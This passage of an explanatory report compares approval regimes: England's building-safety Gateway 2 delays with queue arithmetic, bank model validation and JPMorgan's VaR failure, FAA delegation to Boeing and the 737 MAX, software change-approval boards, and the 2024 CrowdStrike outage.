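The rate in the last column rose to 92% in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). Refusals have become rarer, but nearly half of all cases closed up to August ended without a decision on the design, about the same share as in 2025.

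Decisions take much longer than the law allows. The April–June medians below are from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and the later figures are from its November update.

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time to approval, April–June 2026 | Median time to approval, 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to unsafe exteriors | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks |
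| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |

The long wait for exterior repairs is itself a safety problem, because many of these projects replace dangerous cladding on buildings where people already live. A review that takes 32 weeks instead of eight can leave residents at risk for almost six more months.

The regulator's backlog has also grown, from 1,505 applications in progress at the end of June 2026 to 1,706 on 5 October, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). Part of the increase came from developers hurrying to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October. Applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October.

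### Weak applications or too few reviewers

Regulators and developers blame each other for the delays, and both have evidence. Tim Galloway, the regulator's deputy director, gave Apps examples of bad applications in *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’*. Some did not show that the foundations could support the building. In others, the applicant's own analysis showed smoke entering evacuation routes. Some proposals to replace cladding did not show that the new material was less combustible than the old.

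The technical standards had hardly changed, so competent designers should have been able to show that their buildings met them. The regulator says that each request for missing information can add several weeks, and that well-prepared applications go through about 50% faster. Some of that difference may arise because careful applicants have simpler buildings.

Developers reply that they did not know what evidence the regulator wanted. The regulator admits that its guidance on applications appeared much later than it would have liked, because the regulations were about a year late. The G15, a group of London housing associations, supported the new system in principle but told the Lords committee that requirements were unclear and decisions inconsistent. Some of its members' applications had taken 40 weeks or more. The committee's chair thought it unreasonable to expect applicants to meet a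 standard without knowing how the regulator would assess it. The regulator was therefore partly responsible for some of the "weak" applications.

The regulator has been short of reviewers. It at first borrowed specialists from councils, fire services and private firms, and in 2025 a team took five or six weeks on average to meet for the first time. That left two or three weeks to review work on an existing building, for which the limit was eight weeks. Inside Housing's *Capacity must increase at Building Safety Regulator as delays ‘causing real problems’* reports that a lawyer told a conference one client had waited 13 weeks just for an acknowledgement.

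The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) covers 91 older applications for new buildings and lists 74 obstacles to their progress. Some applications have several obstacles, and 25 have none listed. Of the obstacles, 52 lay with a building inspector, an engineer or another specialist, and only 11 with the applicant. The regulator had little reason to exaggerate its own shortage of staff. However, the list covers only applications still under review, so it leaves out those too incomplete to get that far.

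Refusals were also slow, taking a median of 27 weeks in late 2025, compared with 32 for approvals. Some of that time went on letting applicants fix their designs, but a regulator with enough engineers should not need six months to find that a building lacks adequate foundations. Poor applications explain many of the rejections, but the wait for complete applications was probably due more to the shortage of reviewers.

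### The arithmetic of a queue

Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues, connects the backlog to the waiting time:

cases in the system = arrivals per week × average weeks each case spends there

If ten people an hour enter a café and each stays for half an hour, there are five people inside on average. The law holds over the long run for any queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, regardless of the order in which cases are handled.

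In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the regulator received about 39 applications a week for internal refurbishment and had 1,116 in progress, which implies an average wait of about 29 weeks (1,116 ÷ 39). The queue had been growing, from 952 cases at the end of June, so someone joining it in November could expect to wait longer.

To bring the average wait down to the legal limit of eight weeks, the regulator would have to reduce the backlog to 39 × 8 = 312 cases, which means clearing about 800 cases on top of the new arrivals. To do that within a year, it would have to close about 55 cases a week, 40% more than arrive. Afterwards, 39 a week would be enough. If the regulator hired only enough reviewers to keep up with arrivals, the queue would stop growing but the wait would stay at 29 weeks.

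The regulator did a similar calculation in June, without naming the law. It multiplied 43 arrivals a week by the median approval time of 28 weeks and expected a backlog of 1,200 to 1,250, but the actual backlog was 952. Invalid applications probably account for much of the gap. They usually leave the queue after about a week, so the average application spends less time there than an approved one.

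Weak applications lengthen the queue mainly when they take up specialists' time. Rejecting an incomplete form in a few days takes little of that time, but an application that passes validation and then needs three rounds of questions may take as much work as two good ones.

### Reforms since 2025

By 2025 the regulator's leadership accepted that Gateway 2 needed to change. Andy Roe, its incoming chair, was quoted in a Commons debate as calling it a process "designed in good faith that does not work" (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions)*, 2025).

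In August 2025, the regulator set up an Innovation Unit with its own inspectors and engineers to assess new buildings, which removed the weeks spent assembling a team. From September, it also sent batches of other applications to engineering firms. It planned to let more projects get approval for groundworks and foundations first and the rest of the building later. In January 2026, the government moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, but this gave it no new powers, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026).

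The median time to approve a new building fell from 43 weeks in mid-2025 to 22 a year later, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026), and then to 20. Part of the fall is due to the regulator reporting complex cases separately, which took a median of 32 weeks in April–June 2026. But approvals probably did get faster, since the older system had also been slow with ordinary cases.

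The Innovation Unit's first results looked much better than its later ones. By October 2025 it had made six final decisions in a median of 22 working days, against a target of 65. The easiest cases finish first, so a new unit's early figures will almost always look good. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* (2026) has a similar bias. It gives a median of 16 weeks for refurbishment applications submitted in 2026, half the overall figure. But no application submitted in 2026 and decided by the start of August could have taken more than about 30 weeks, and the slow ones were still undecided.

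Waits for approval of exterior repairs improved later and by less. In October 2025 the regulator reported that hiring for the new-build unit had worsened the shortage of specialists for these repairs. It began a separate improvement plan for exterior repairs in April 2026, and the median wait fell from 39 weeks in March–May (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) to 32 by November. Clearing old cases can keep the median high for a while, because each long wait enters the figures only when the case closes. Waits for internal refurbishment, the largest group, had not shortened by November. The government has consulted on simpler rules for work inside individual flats and for small jobs such as replacing fire doors, which could free reviewers for riskier projects.

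The higher approval rate is harder to interpret than the shorter waits. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, and reviewers now talk to them more during the assessment. But ministers want 1.5 million new homes, and a regulator that publishes the number of homes it has "cleared" is under some pressure to approve them. The figures don't show whether designs have improved or reviews have become more lenient. Inspecting finished buildings could help, but by November 2026 no new building that had passed Gateway 2 had reached the final assessment at Gateway 3.

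## Reviewers employed by the firm they check: bank models and the Boeing 737 MAX

England's building regulator stopped developers from choosing their own reviewers and then could not find enough reviewers. A regulator can avoid that shortage by requiring each firm to employ its own reviewers and keep them separate from the people whose work they check. The regulator then supervises the quality of the reviews, which requires far fewer specialists, and secret material stays inside the firm.

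US bank supervisors let a bank's own employees review the models the bank uses to measure risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further by letting some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on the government's behalf.

### Independent validation inside banks

A bank model turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount that a trading desk could lose tomorrow. Banks keep these models secret, partly because rivals who knew a bank's methods and positions could trade against it. Banks also have a reason to prefer low estimates of risk. Regulators require them to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, known as capital, and riskier assets require more of it. Large banks calculate much of that risk themselves, so lower estimates reduce the capital they need and let them trade more or buy back shares.

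*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, told banks how to control their models. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These critics need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. For example, a mathematician who finds a flaw must be able to make a trading desk fix it.

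Checking a model in this way is called validation. Under SR 11-7, the validators were generally staff who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the verdict. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent person had to review it critically and carry out further checks. Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examined the design, the assumptions and the evidence for the chosen method.
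- **Ongoing monitoring.** They checked that the bank had installed the model correctly, was using it for its intended purpose and had kept it up to date as markets changed. They could also compare its results with those of another model.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compared the model's forecasts with what happened.

The last of these works well for value-at-risk (VaR), a common measure of trading risk. A desk with a one-day 95% VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, which is 12 or 13 days in a 250-day year. If it does so on 30 days, the model is probably understating the risk.

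Banks had to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. If validators found a weakness, or lacked the data to test a model properly, senior managers could restrict its use, adjust its output or also rely on a second model.

Federal law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank, including those it keeps secret, and question its staff under oath. Supervisors must keep what they learn confidential, and a bank that gives them legally privileged documents does not lose the privilege against anyone else. Examiners can therefore read a validator's report and ask for the model behind it, but they cannot repeat every validation, so they mostly depend on the bank's own reviewers having done the job.

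### JPMorgan's new risk model

Within a year of SR 11-7, JPMorgan, the largest bank in the United States, approved a model that helped to hide one of the biggest trading losses in its history. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, ran a portfolio of credit derivatives from London. These contracts were in effect bets on whether companies would pay their debts. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the loss, described the events in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

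In late 2011 JPMorgan's senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank needs. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost between $400 million and $516 million. The office's head of credit trading suggested a cheaper plan, which he expected to cut about $7 billion from the total by changing the models and only $2 billion by changing what the office owned.

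In the summer of 2011, he had already asked the office's senior quantitative analyst to build new VaR models that would give lower figures. The analyst defended the new models to investigators by saying that losses had not exceeded the old model's VaR on any day of the previous year. If that VaR had been a true 95% figure and the days were independent, the probability of such a year would have been about three in a million. The old model therefore probably overstated that portfolio's risk that year. But a quiet year is little evidence of how risky a larger portfolio would be in a worse year, and SR 11-7 had warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times.

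In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Its staff hurried the new model through approval rather than reduce the office's positions. They said the model would lower the portfolio's VaR by 44%. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which validated the bank's models, approved it despite open questions about how it worked and how the office would run it.

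JPMorgan set up a task force to investigate the loss, and in 2013 it reported that the review of the model had been inadequate. The validators had concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the office that wanted the model. They had required only limited testing against past results and had not compared the new model's figures with the old one's. They noticed that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, which they considered error-prone. They approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but nobody followed up.

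To measure how much a rate had moved, one of the spreadsheets should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every movement the formula measured. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet would have produced 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%.

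The new model cut the office's reported VaR by 50% on its first day, and neither limit was a problem any longer. The validators had read the method, but if they had also spent a day running both models on the same positions, they would have seen that the new model's figure was about half the old one's and needed explaining. The people seeking approval had predicted most of that drop and presented it as a benefit.

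### From a lower figure to a $6.2 billion loss

With more room under the limit, the traders bought billions of dollars more in derivatives. The portfolio's face value tripled in three months, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. Under the old model, the portfolio would have breached the limits again. JPMorgan stopped the trading in March and restored the old model in May, which nearly doubled the reported VaR. By December the losses had passed $6.2 billion.

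A better validation might not have prevented this, because managers were ignoring other warnings that did not depend on a validator. JPMorgan had five kinds of risk limit or warning level for the portfolio, and the office breached all of them, more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. It exceeded one limit for 71 trading days in a row. The head of the office wrote that she did not remember this limit and that it was out of date.

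Another of the bank's models estimated, with 99% confidence, the most that a portfolio could lose in a bad year. At the end of February, its estimate for the office was $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage". He later testified that it had been accurate, and Levin cited its close match with the final loss as proof that risk models can work. One case cannot prove that much, since a loss at the 99% level should be rare and the model did not forecast that one would happen in 2012. The sudden rise was the useful warning, and it came before the largest purchases in the second half of March.

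The office also tried to lower its capital requirement without changing any model. Two models applied to two groups of derivatives, and the analyst proposed dividing the positions between the groups in whatever way produced the lowest total requirement. Colleagues rebuked him for putting this in an email, and the bank's central quantitative team then helped him divide the positions this way.

### Validators whom the bank could ignore

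After the loss, OCC examiners reviewed how JPMorgan approved its VaR models in general and found the bank using 40 models that its validators had disapproved. The office had used another model for several years without approval. The validators had not finished reviewing it because the developers never sent the documents they asked for, and they had not reported this to senior management.

The Model Review Group formally had independence, access and the power to reject models, but it depended on developers for information, and business units could start using a model without its consent. The examiners wrote that the group lacked "stature" in the firm, since it sometimes approved models in which it had found serious defects. They judged the bank's management of VaR models unsafe and unsound and made the bank increase its risk-weighted assets.

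The OCC also failed to notice when JPMorgan changed its VaR model. The bank did not submit the new model for approval because it meant to use it for internal limits and investor reports, not for calculating capital. The OCC decided only afterwards that the bank should have sought approval. Legal access to a bank's records is of limited use if examiners do not know there is something new to look at.

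Levin proposed that regulators require standard models, and that a bank wanting to use an unusual technique first prove it at least as accurate as the old one. The second requirement would have caught the office's model, since nobody had made that comparison. Standard models would be harder to manipulate and easier to supervise, but one bad assumption in them could understate the risk at every bank at once.

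### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but leaves much more for each bank to decide.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
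| Validators | Generally staff with no role in the model and no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and how often it changes |
| Banks concerned | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
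| Bank that ignores the guidance | OCC cited it against JPMorgan | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The last row shows the biggest change. In 2012 the OCC criticised JPMorgan's validators for failing to provide the effective challenge "required by regulatory guidance". An examiner can no longer rely on that argument alone. Supervisors may still act if poor control of models results in a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's main finding against JPMorgan was of "unsafe and unsound" practices, but such findings are easier to establish after a loss than before one.

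A bank may also use a model before validation is complete if, for example, the business need is urgent. It should then inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider controls such as a cap on its use. JPMorgan's traders could have called their breached limit an urgent need. A cap on how much they could buy until validation was complete would have protected the bank better than the approval they got.

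The regulators excluded simple arithmetic, including in spreadsheets, from the definition of a model. A VaR model would still count if it ran on spreadsheets, because it uses statistical theory, but a bank might wrongly treat the formulas around it as arithmetic. The regulators also excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. Until the agencies issue something more specific, banks have to decide how to control these systems.

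The guidance also covers models that a bank buys from a supplier who will not reveal the code or data. The bank should learn what it can about the design and then test how well the model's results match actual events. This testing lets a reviewer assess a model despite the secrecy when outcomes are frequent, as with daily trading losses, but it is of little help when the failure that matters is rare and fatal.

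### How the FAA delegates approval

The FAA certifies a new type of airliner only once it is satisfied that the design meets thousands of requirements. The agency has never had enough engineers to check them all, and Congress allows it to delegate the work to private individuals and organisations. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

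For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers. The companies paid them, but they discussed their findings directly with the agency. A rule adopted in 2005 allows the FAA to instead authorise a whole organisation, which chooses and manages its own delegated staff. Boeing has had such an authorisation since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated unit, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them.

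A delegated engineer examines the drawings, analyses and test results for a component and decides whether it complies with the rules. That decision counts as the FAA's own finding. The agency chooses which subjects to delegate and can take any of them back. It is supposed to concentrate on the parts of the design that are new or critical to safety, but it can do that only if it knows which parts those are.

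### The growth of the 737 MAX's flight-control software

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

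In the first version, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only when one sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and another measured high forces on the aircraft, so one faulty sensor could not set it off.

Test flights in 2016 revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. The tail has less effect when the aircraft is slow, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It also removed the second condition, because the forces are small in slow flight. MCAS now depended on a single angle sensor. It could act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it, and two uncorrected activations would move the tail by 5 degrees.

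The safety assessment had to rate the severity of an unwanted activation, because the rating determined how reliable the system had to be. Boeing rated it "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". Under the FAA's guidance, a major failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than about once in a billion. Within those limits, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have up to about 30 major failures a year and one catastrophic failure about every 330 years. A designer can meet the target for major failures with a single sensor, but not the target for catastrophic ones.

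The "major" rating relied on pilots recognising the problem and reacting within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor that might cause it. A failed sensor would set off several other warnings, and pilots would have to work out which one mattered. Boeing kept the rating when it gave MCAS more authority.

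### Who did not hear about the change

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the new version, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still contained the 0.6-degree limit.

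Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. According to minutes obtained by the House transportation committee, Boeing employees decided in 2013, with a delegated engineer's agreement, to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an older system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

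In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. That November, after trying the aircraft in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but he did not correct his statements to them. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

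The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty angle sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

### Pressure on delegated engineers

Boeing's delegated engineers had the relevant expertise. In 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle sensor, the fault that later brought down both aircraft. The House committee found that this concern never reached the FAA. It also found that several delegated engineers knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had considered the outcome catastrophic.

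These engineers may have believed that colleagues had dealt with the problem, and nobody has established that managers ordered them to keep quiet. But in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which the committee published, 39% of the delegated staff who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey covered the delegated unit in general rather than MCAS, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

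Moving the engineers to the FAA's payroll would not have removed all the pressure. The committee described agency managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one case, FAA engineers wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables because they thought debris from a broken engine could cut them. Their managers accepted Boeing's argument for leaving the design unchanged.

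### The 2020 law and Boeing's delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It makes several changes to delegation:

- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a large manufacturer selects for its delegated unit.
- Managers who interfere with a delegated engineer's work can face civil penalties, and the engineers may speak directly to FAA staff.
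- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last two rules closely address what went wrong in 2016. They would have put MCAS on the FAA's own list and required someone at the agency to examine the few seconds Boeing allowed for a pilot to respond. But they still depend on the manufacturer to recognise a system as critical and to report it again when it changes.

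The law also set up a panel of outside experts, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. By then, the company had reorganised the delegated unit so that its engineers no longer answered to aircraft programme managers. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but found that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and the order of layoffs.

An allegation from the same period suggests that the danger was real. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had found, correctly in the FAA's view, that the aircraft did not comply. The new law had been in force for almost three years by then.

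The FAA has nevertheless been giving work back to Boeing. It had withdrawn the company's right to issue airworthiness certificates, which declare each finished plane safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This gives the FAA a useful comparison, because its own inspectors also see planes from the same production line. It had also renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025.

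### Pay, access and the power to refuse

In both systems, a refusal can cost the reviewer's employer money. The systems differ most in what happens after the refusal.

| | JPMorgan's model validators in 2012 | Boeing's delegated engineers during the MAX's certification |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | From the bank | From Boeing |
| Reporting line | Separate from the trading office | Boeing managers, with findings made on the FAA's behalf |
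| Access | Broad in principle, but developers withheld documents | Close to the design and its test data |
| Resources | Too little stature to make developers cooperate | Large unit, but few FAA staff to supervise it |
| Power to refuse | Bank used disapproved models anyway | A finding of non-compliance could legally block approval |

An aircraft cannot carry passengers without its certificate, so a delegated engineer's refusal has legal force. A manager who wants the plane delivered must change the engineer's mind or find another engineer. At JPMorgan, a trading desk could run a model without the validators' approval. A bank could prevent this with software that rejects unapproved models. Such software would not have stopped the new VaR model, which the validators had approved, but it would have stopped the other 40.

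The reviewers at JPMorgan and Boeing did not decide which changes needed review, a weakness they shared with NASA's engineers before the Columbia accident. JPMorgan decided that its new model did not need to go to the OCC, and Boeing decided that letting MCAS move the tail four times as far did not make the system more hazardous.

The case for delegation is still strong. The reviewers are the designers' own colleagues, whom a government salary might not attract, and they can raise a problem months before an outside reviewer would see the design. The firm's secrets stay inside the firm, which is also an attraction of the internal review bodies at AI companies. Because the reviewers are already there, approval does not have to wait for a regulator to assemble a team.

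The safety record also gives delegation some support. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US airline had a crash that killed dozens of people, and the FAA relied on delegated staff throughout. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, so the record shows only that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, not that it was harmless. Most of the aircraft were also developments of well-understood designs, for which delegated engineers could apply settled rules. MCAS was a new function whose danger depended on how startled pilots would behave, and Boeing's engineers had no more experience with that question than the FAA's.

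## Approving frequent changes: software releases and medical devices

JPMorgan and Boeing each failed to control one important change, but firms that depend on software make changes constantly. *Implementing technology change*, a review of British financial firms by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that firms in its sample made an average of 35,000 changes each to their live systems in 2019, nearly 100 a day.

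No firm could produce a certificate like a bridge designer's for every one of these changes. Some firms send changes to a committee. Others rely on colleagues' approval and automated tests, then watch what happens after release. The US medical device regulator can instead approve a range of future changes in advance.

### How a change approval board works

A change approval board, or change advisory board, is a committee that reviews proposed changes to live systems. An engineer typically files a request that describes the change, its risks and how to undo it. Managers and specialists from outside the engineer's team approve, postpone or reject each request at a scheduled meeting, often weekly. Urgent repairs can take a faster route.

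Boards help firms comply with segregation of duties, a common rule that nobody may both write and approve the same change. They can also notice clashes, such as two teams planning to shut down connected systems on the same night. But DORA's *Streamlining change approval* points out that board members are far from the work and may not understand what a change will do. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google Cloud research programme that studies how organisations deliver software.

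A board also has little time to review each change. Large organisations can have dozens or hundreds of changes a day, according to O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*. At 40 a day, a board that meets for two hours every five working days would face 200 requests and have 36 seconds for each.

Teams that have to wait for approval tend to combine their changes into larger releases. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others. A release of 80 changes then has about an 80% chance of containing at least one failure, because 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80. Releasing the 80 changes separately would produce as many failures on average, but the engineers would know which change caused each failure.

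Firms that release every day replace the board with several quicker checks:

- **Peer review.** A colleague, usually from the same team, reads the change before it joins the main code.
- **Automated tests.** Software runs the new version through prepared cases and blocks it if any of them fails.
- **Canary release.** The firm gives the new version to a small share of users first, perhaps 10%, and expands the group as confidence grows.
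- **Rollback.** If monitoring reveals a problem, engineers restore the previous version.

The colleague knows the code better than a board does, but is less independent of its author. The last two checks happen after release, so the software is tested on some users, which is acceptable only if the harm to them is small.

A canary release also needs enough users to reveal a fault. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 1,000 machines has about a 63% chance of showing at least one crash, and a group of 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. Neither group will reveal a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year.

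### Surveys of outside approval

DORA's surveys are the best-known evidence against boards. They use four measures of performance. The two for speed are how often a team releases software and how long a finished change takes to reach users. The two for stability are the share of changes that cause a failure needing repair and the time it takes to restore service.

The finding first appeared in DORA's *2014 State of DevOps Report*. Organisations that required outside approval released software more slowly, restored service no faster, and had only negligibly fewer failed changes.

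DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2018* (2018), a survey of nearly 1,900 people, identified a group of cautious teams, about 5% of the total, that released software between once a month and once every six months. Typically 16–30% of their changes failed, and they took the longest to recover, between one and six months. The weakest group released more often and 46–60% of its changes failed, so caution may have prevented some failures. But the stronger groups also released more often, and only 0–15% of their changes failed.

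A year later, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* tested formal approval directly in a survey of almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low-performing group. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. They found support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which then fail more often.

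The ratio of 2.6 sounds worse than it is, because only 12% of respondents were low performers. If half of all respondents had a formal process, about 17% of them would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest, so most teams with a board would still perform reasonably well. Part of the gap also follows from how performance is defined, since two of the four measures are of speed and waiting for a board slows teams down.

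The finding on failed changes matters more for safety, but the survey could not measure failure rates precisely. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest of which covered 0% to 15%. If a board cut a firm's failures from 10% of changes to 5%, the firm would give the same answer. The FCA found that 1.6% of changes at the firms in its sample caused an incident, so an average firm in that sample could have eliminated failures and stayed in the lowest band.

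The surveys also cannot show whether the board or the poor performance came first. A firm may create a board after several bad failures, and the data would then show a failing firm with a board. Size is another possible explanation. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and thought heavy procedures and tightly connected systems were both to blame. A bank with 40-year-old software might have trouble with releases whether or not it had a board.

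The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, which could also have affected the results. They acknowledged that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with DevOps, an approach that brings together the people who write software and those who run it, and favours frequent releases. People in these organisations may be quicker to blame a board for their problems. Google Cloud also sells tools for releasing software quickly.

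Other surveys had similar findings. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* linked effective change management to automation and less manual approval, but both companies sell automation. None of these surveys could rule out that firms add boards because they are already failing.

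A board that reviews only the riskiest changes may do less harm. *Accelerate*, the DORA researchers' book, reported no correlation between that arrangement and delivery performance, according to *Book thoughts and notes accelerate* on mattorb-com.pages.dev. DORA now recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and relying on peer review and tests for the rest.

### What the records of financial firms show

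The FCA had better data on failures because it collected figures from the change and incident records of 23 firms instead of asking people to choose a range.

| Type of change in 2019 | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major, usually needing a board's approval | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency, with a shortened review | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

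Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provided any assurance. At the average failure rate, about four of every 100 major changes a board approved would have caused an incident.

However, the table does not prove that boards are useless. Firms send them the most complicated changes, which would probably fail more often under any system. A board can also improve changes without rejecting any, if teams prepare more carefully because they know someone will ask questions. Emergency changes got a quicker review without more recorded failures, but engineers often make these changes during an incident, when a new problem may get recorded as part of the old one.

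Smaller and more frequent releases were associated with fewer incidents, as in DORA's data. Governance arrangements in place for more than a year were also associated with fewer incidents, which suggests that formal control and frequent release are compatible. Firms that used DevOps for more of their work had slightly more failures, though the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

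Failed changes can also be unusually damaging. In the records, they caused 7.4% of all incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms classed as highly severe. A failure rate does not show this difference, because it counts a change that inconveniences ten people the same as one that stops a payment system.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers 10 to 12 small updates every day, or about 4,000 a year. One faulty update in a year would be a failure rate of roughly 0.025%, far inside DORA's best band. But one such update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights, hospitals cancelled operations,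 and emergency call centres were disrupted.

The company's main product, the Falcon sensor, monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike changed the sensor by releasing new versions of the code from time to time and by sending out content files that specified what the existing code should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explain that these two kinds of change went through very different checks.

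| Check | New sensor code | Content file of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated and manual tests of each release | Relied on tests from March of the same type of file |
| Automatic validation | Part of a longer process | Passed, because of an error in the validator |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters, then everyone | None |
| Customer's choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | None |
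| Microsoft's certification programme | Covered each new Windows version of the sensor | Covered only content files that existed at the time |

Each content file filled in a template, a form whose fields described suspicious activity. A template that CrowdStrike introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because every test had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike then used the template to send sets of criteria to customers. The first four did not use the 21st field either, and all of them worked.

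On 19 July, a new file required something specific in the 21st field. The validator approved it because the validator's programmers had also assumed there would be 21 values. When the sensor tried to access the 21st value, it read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

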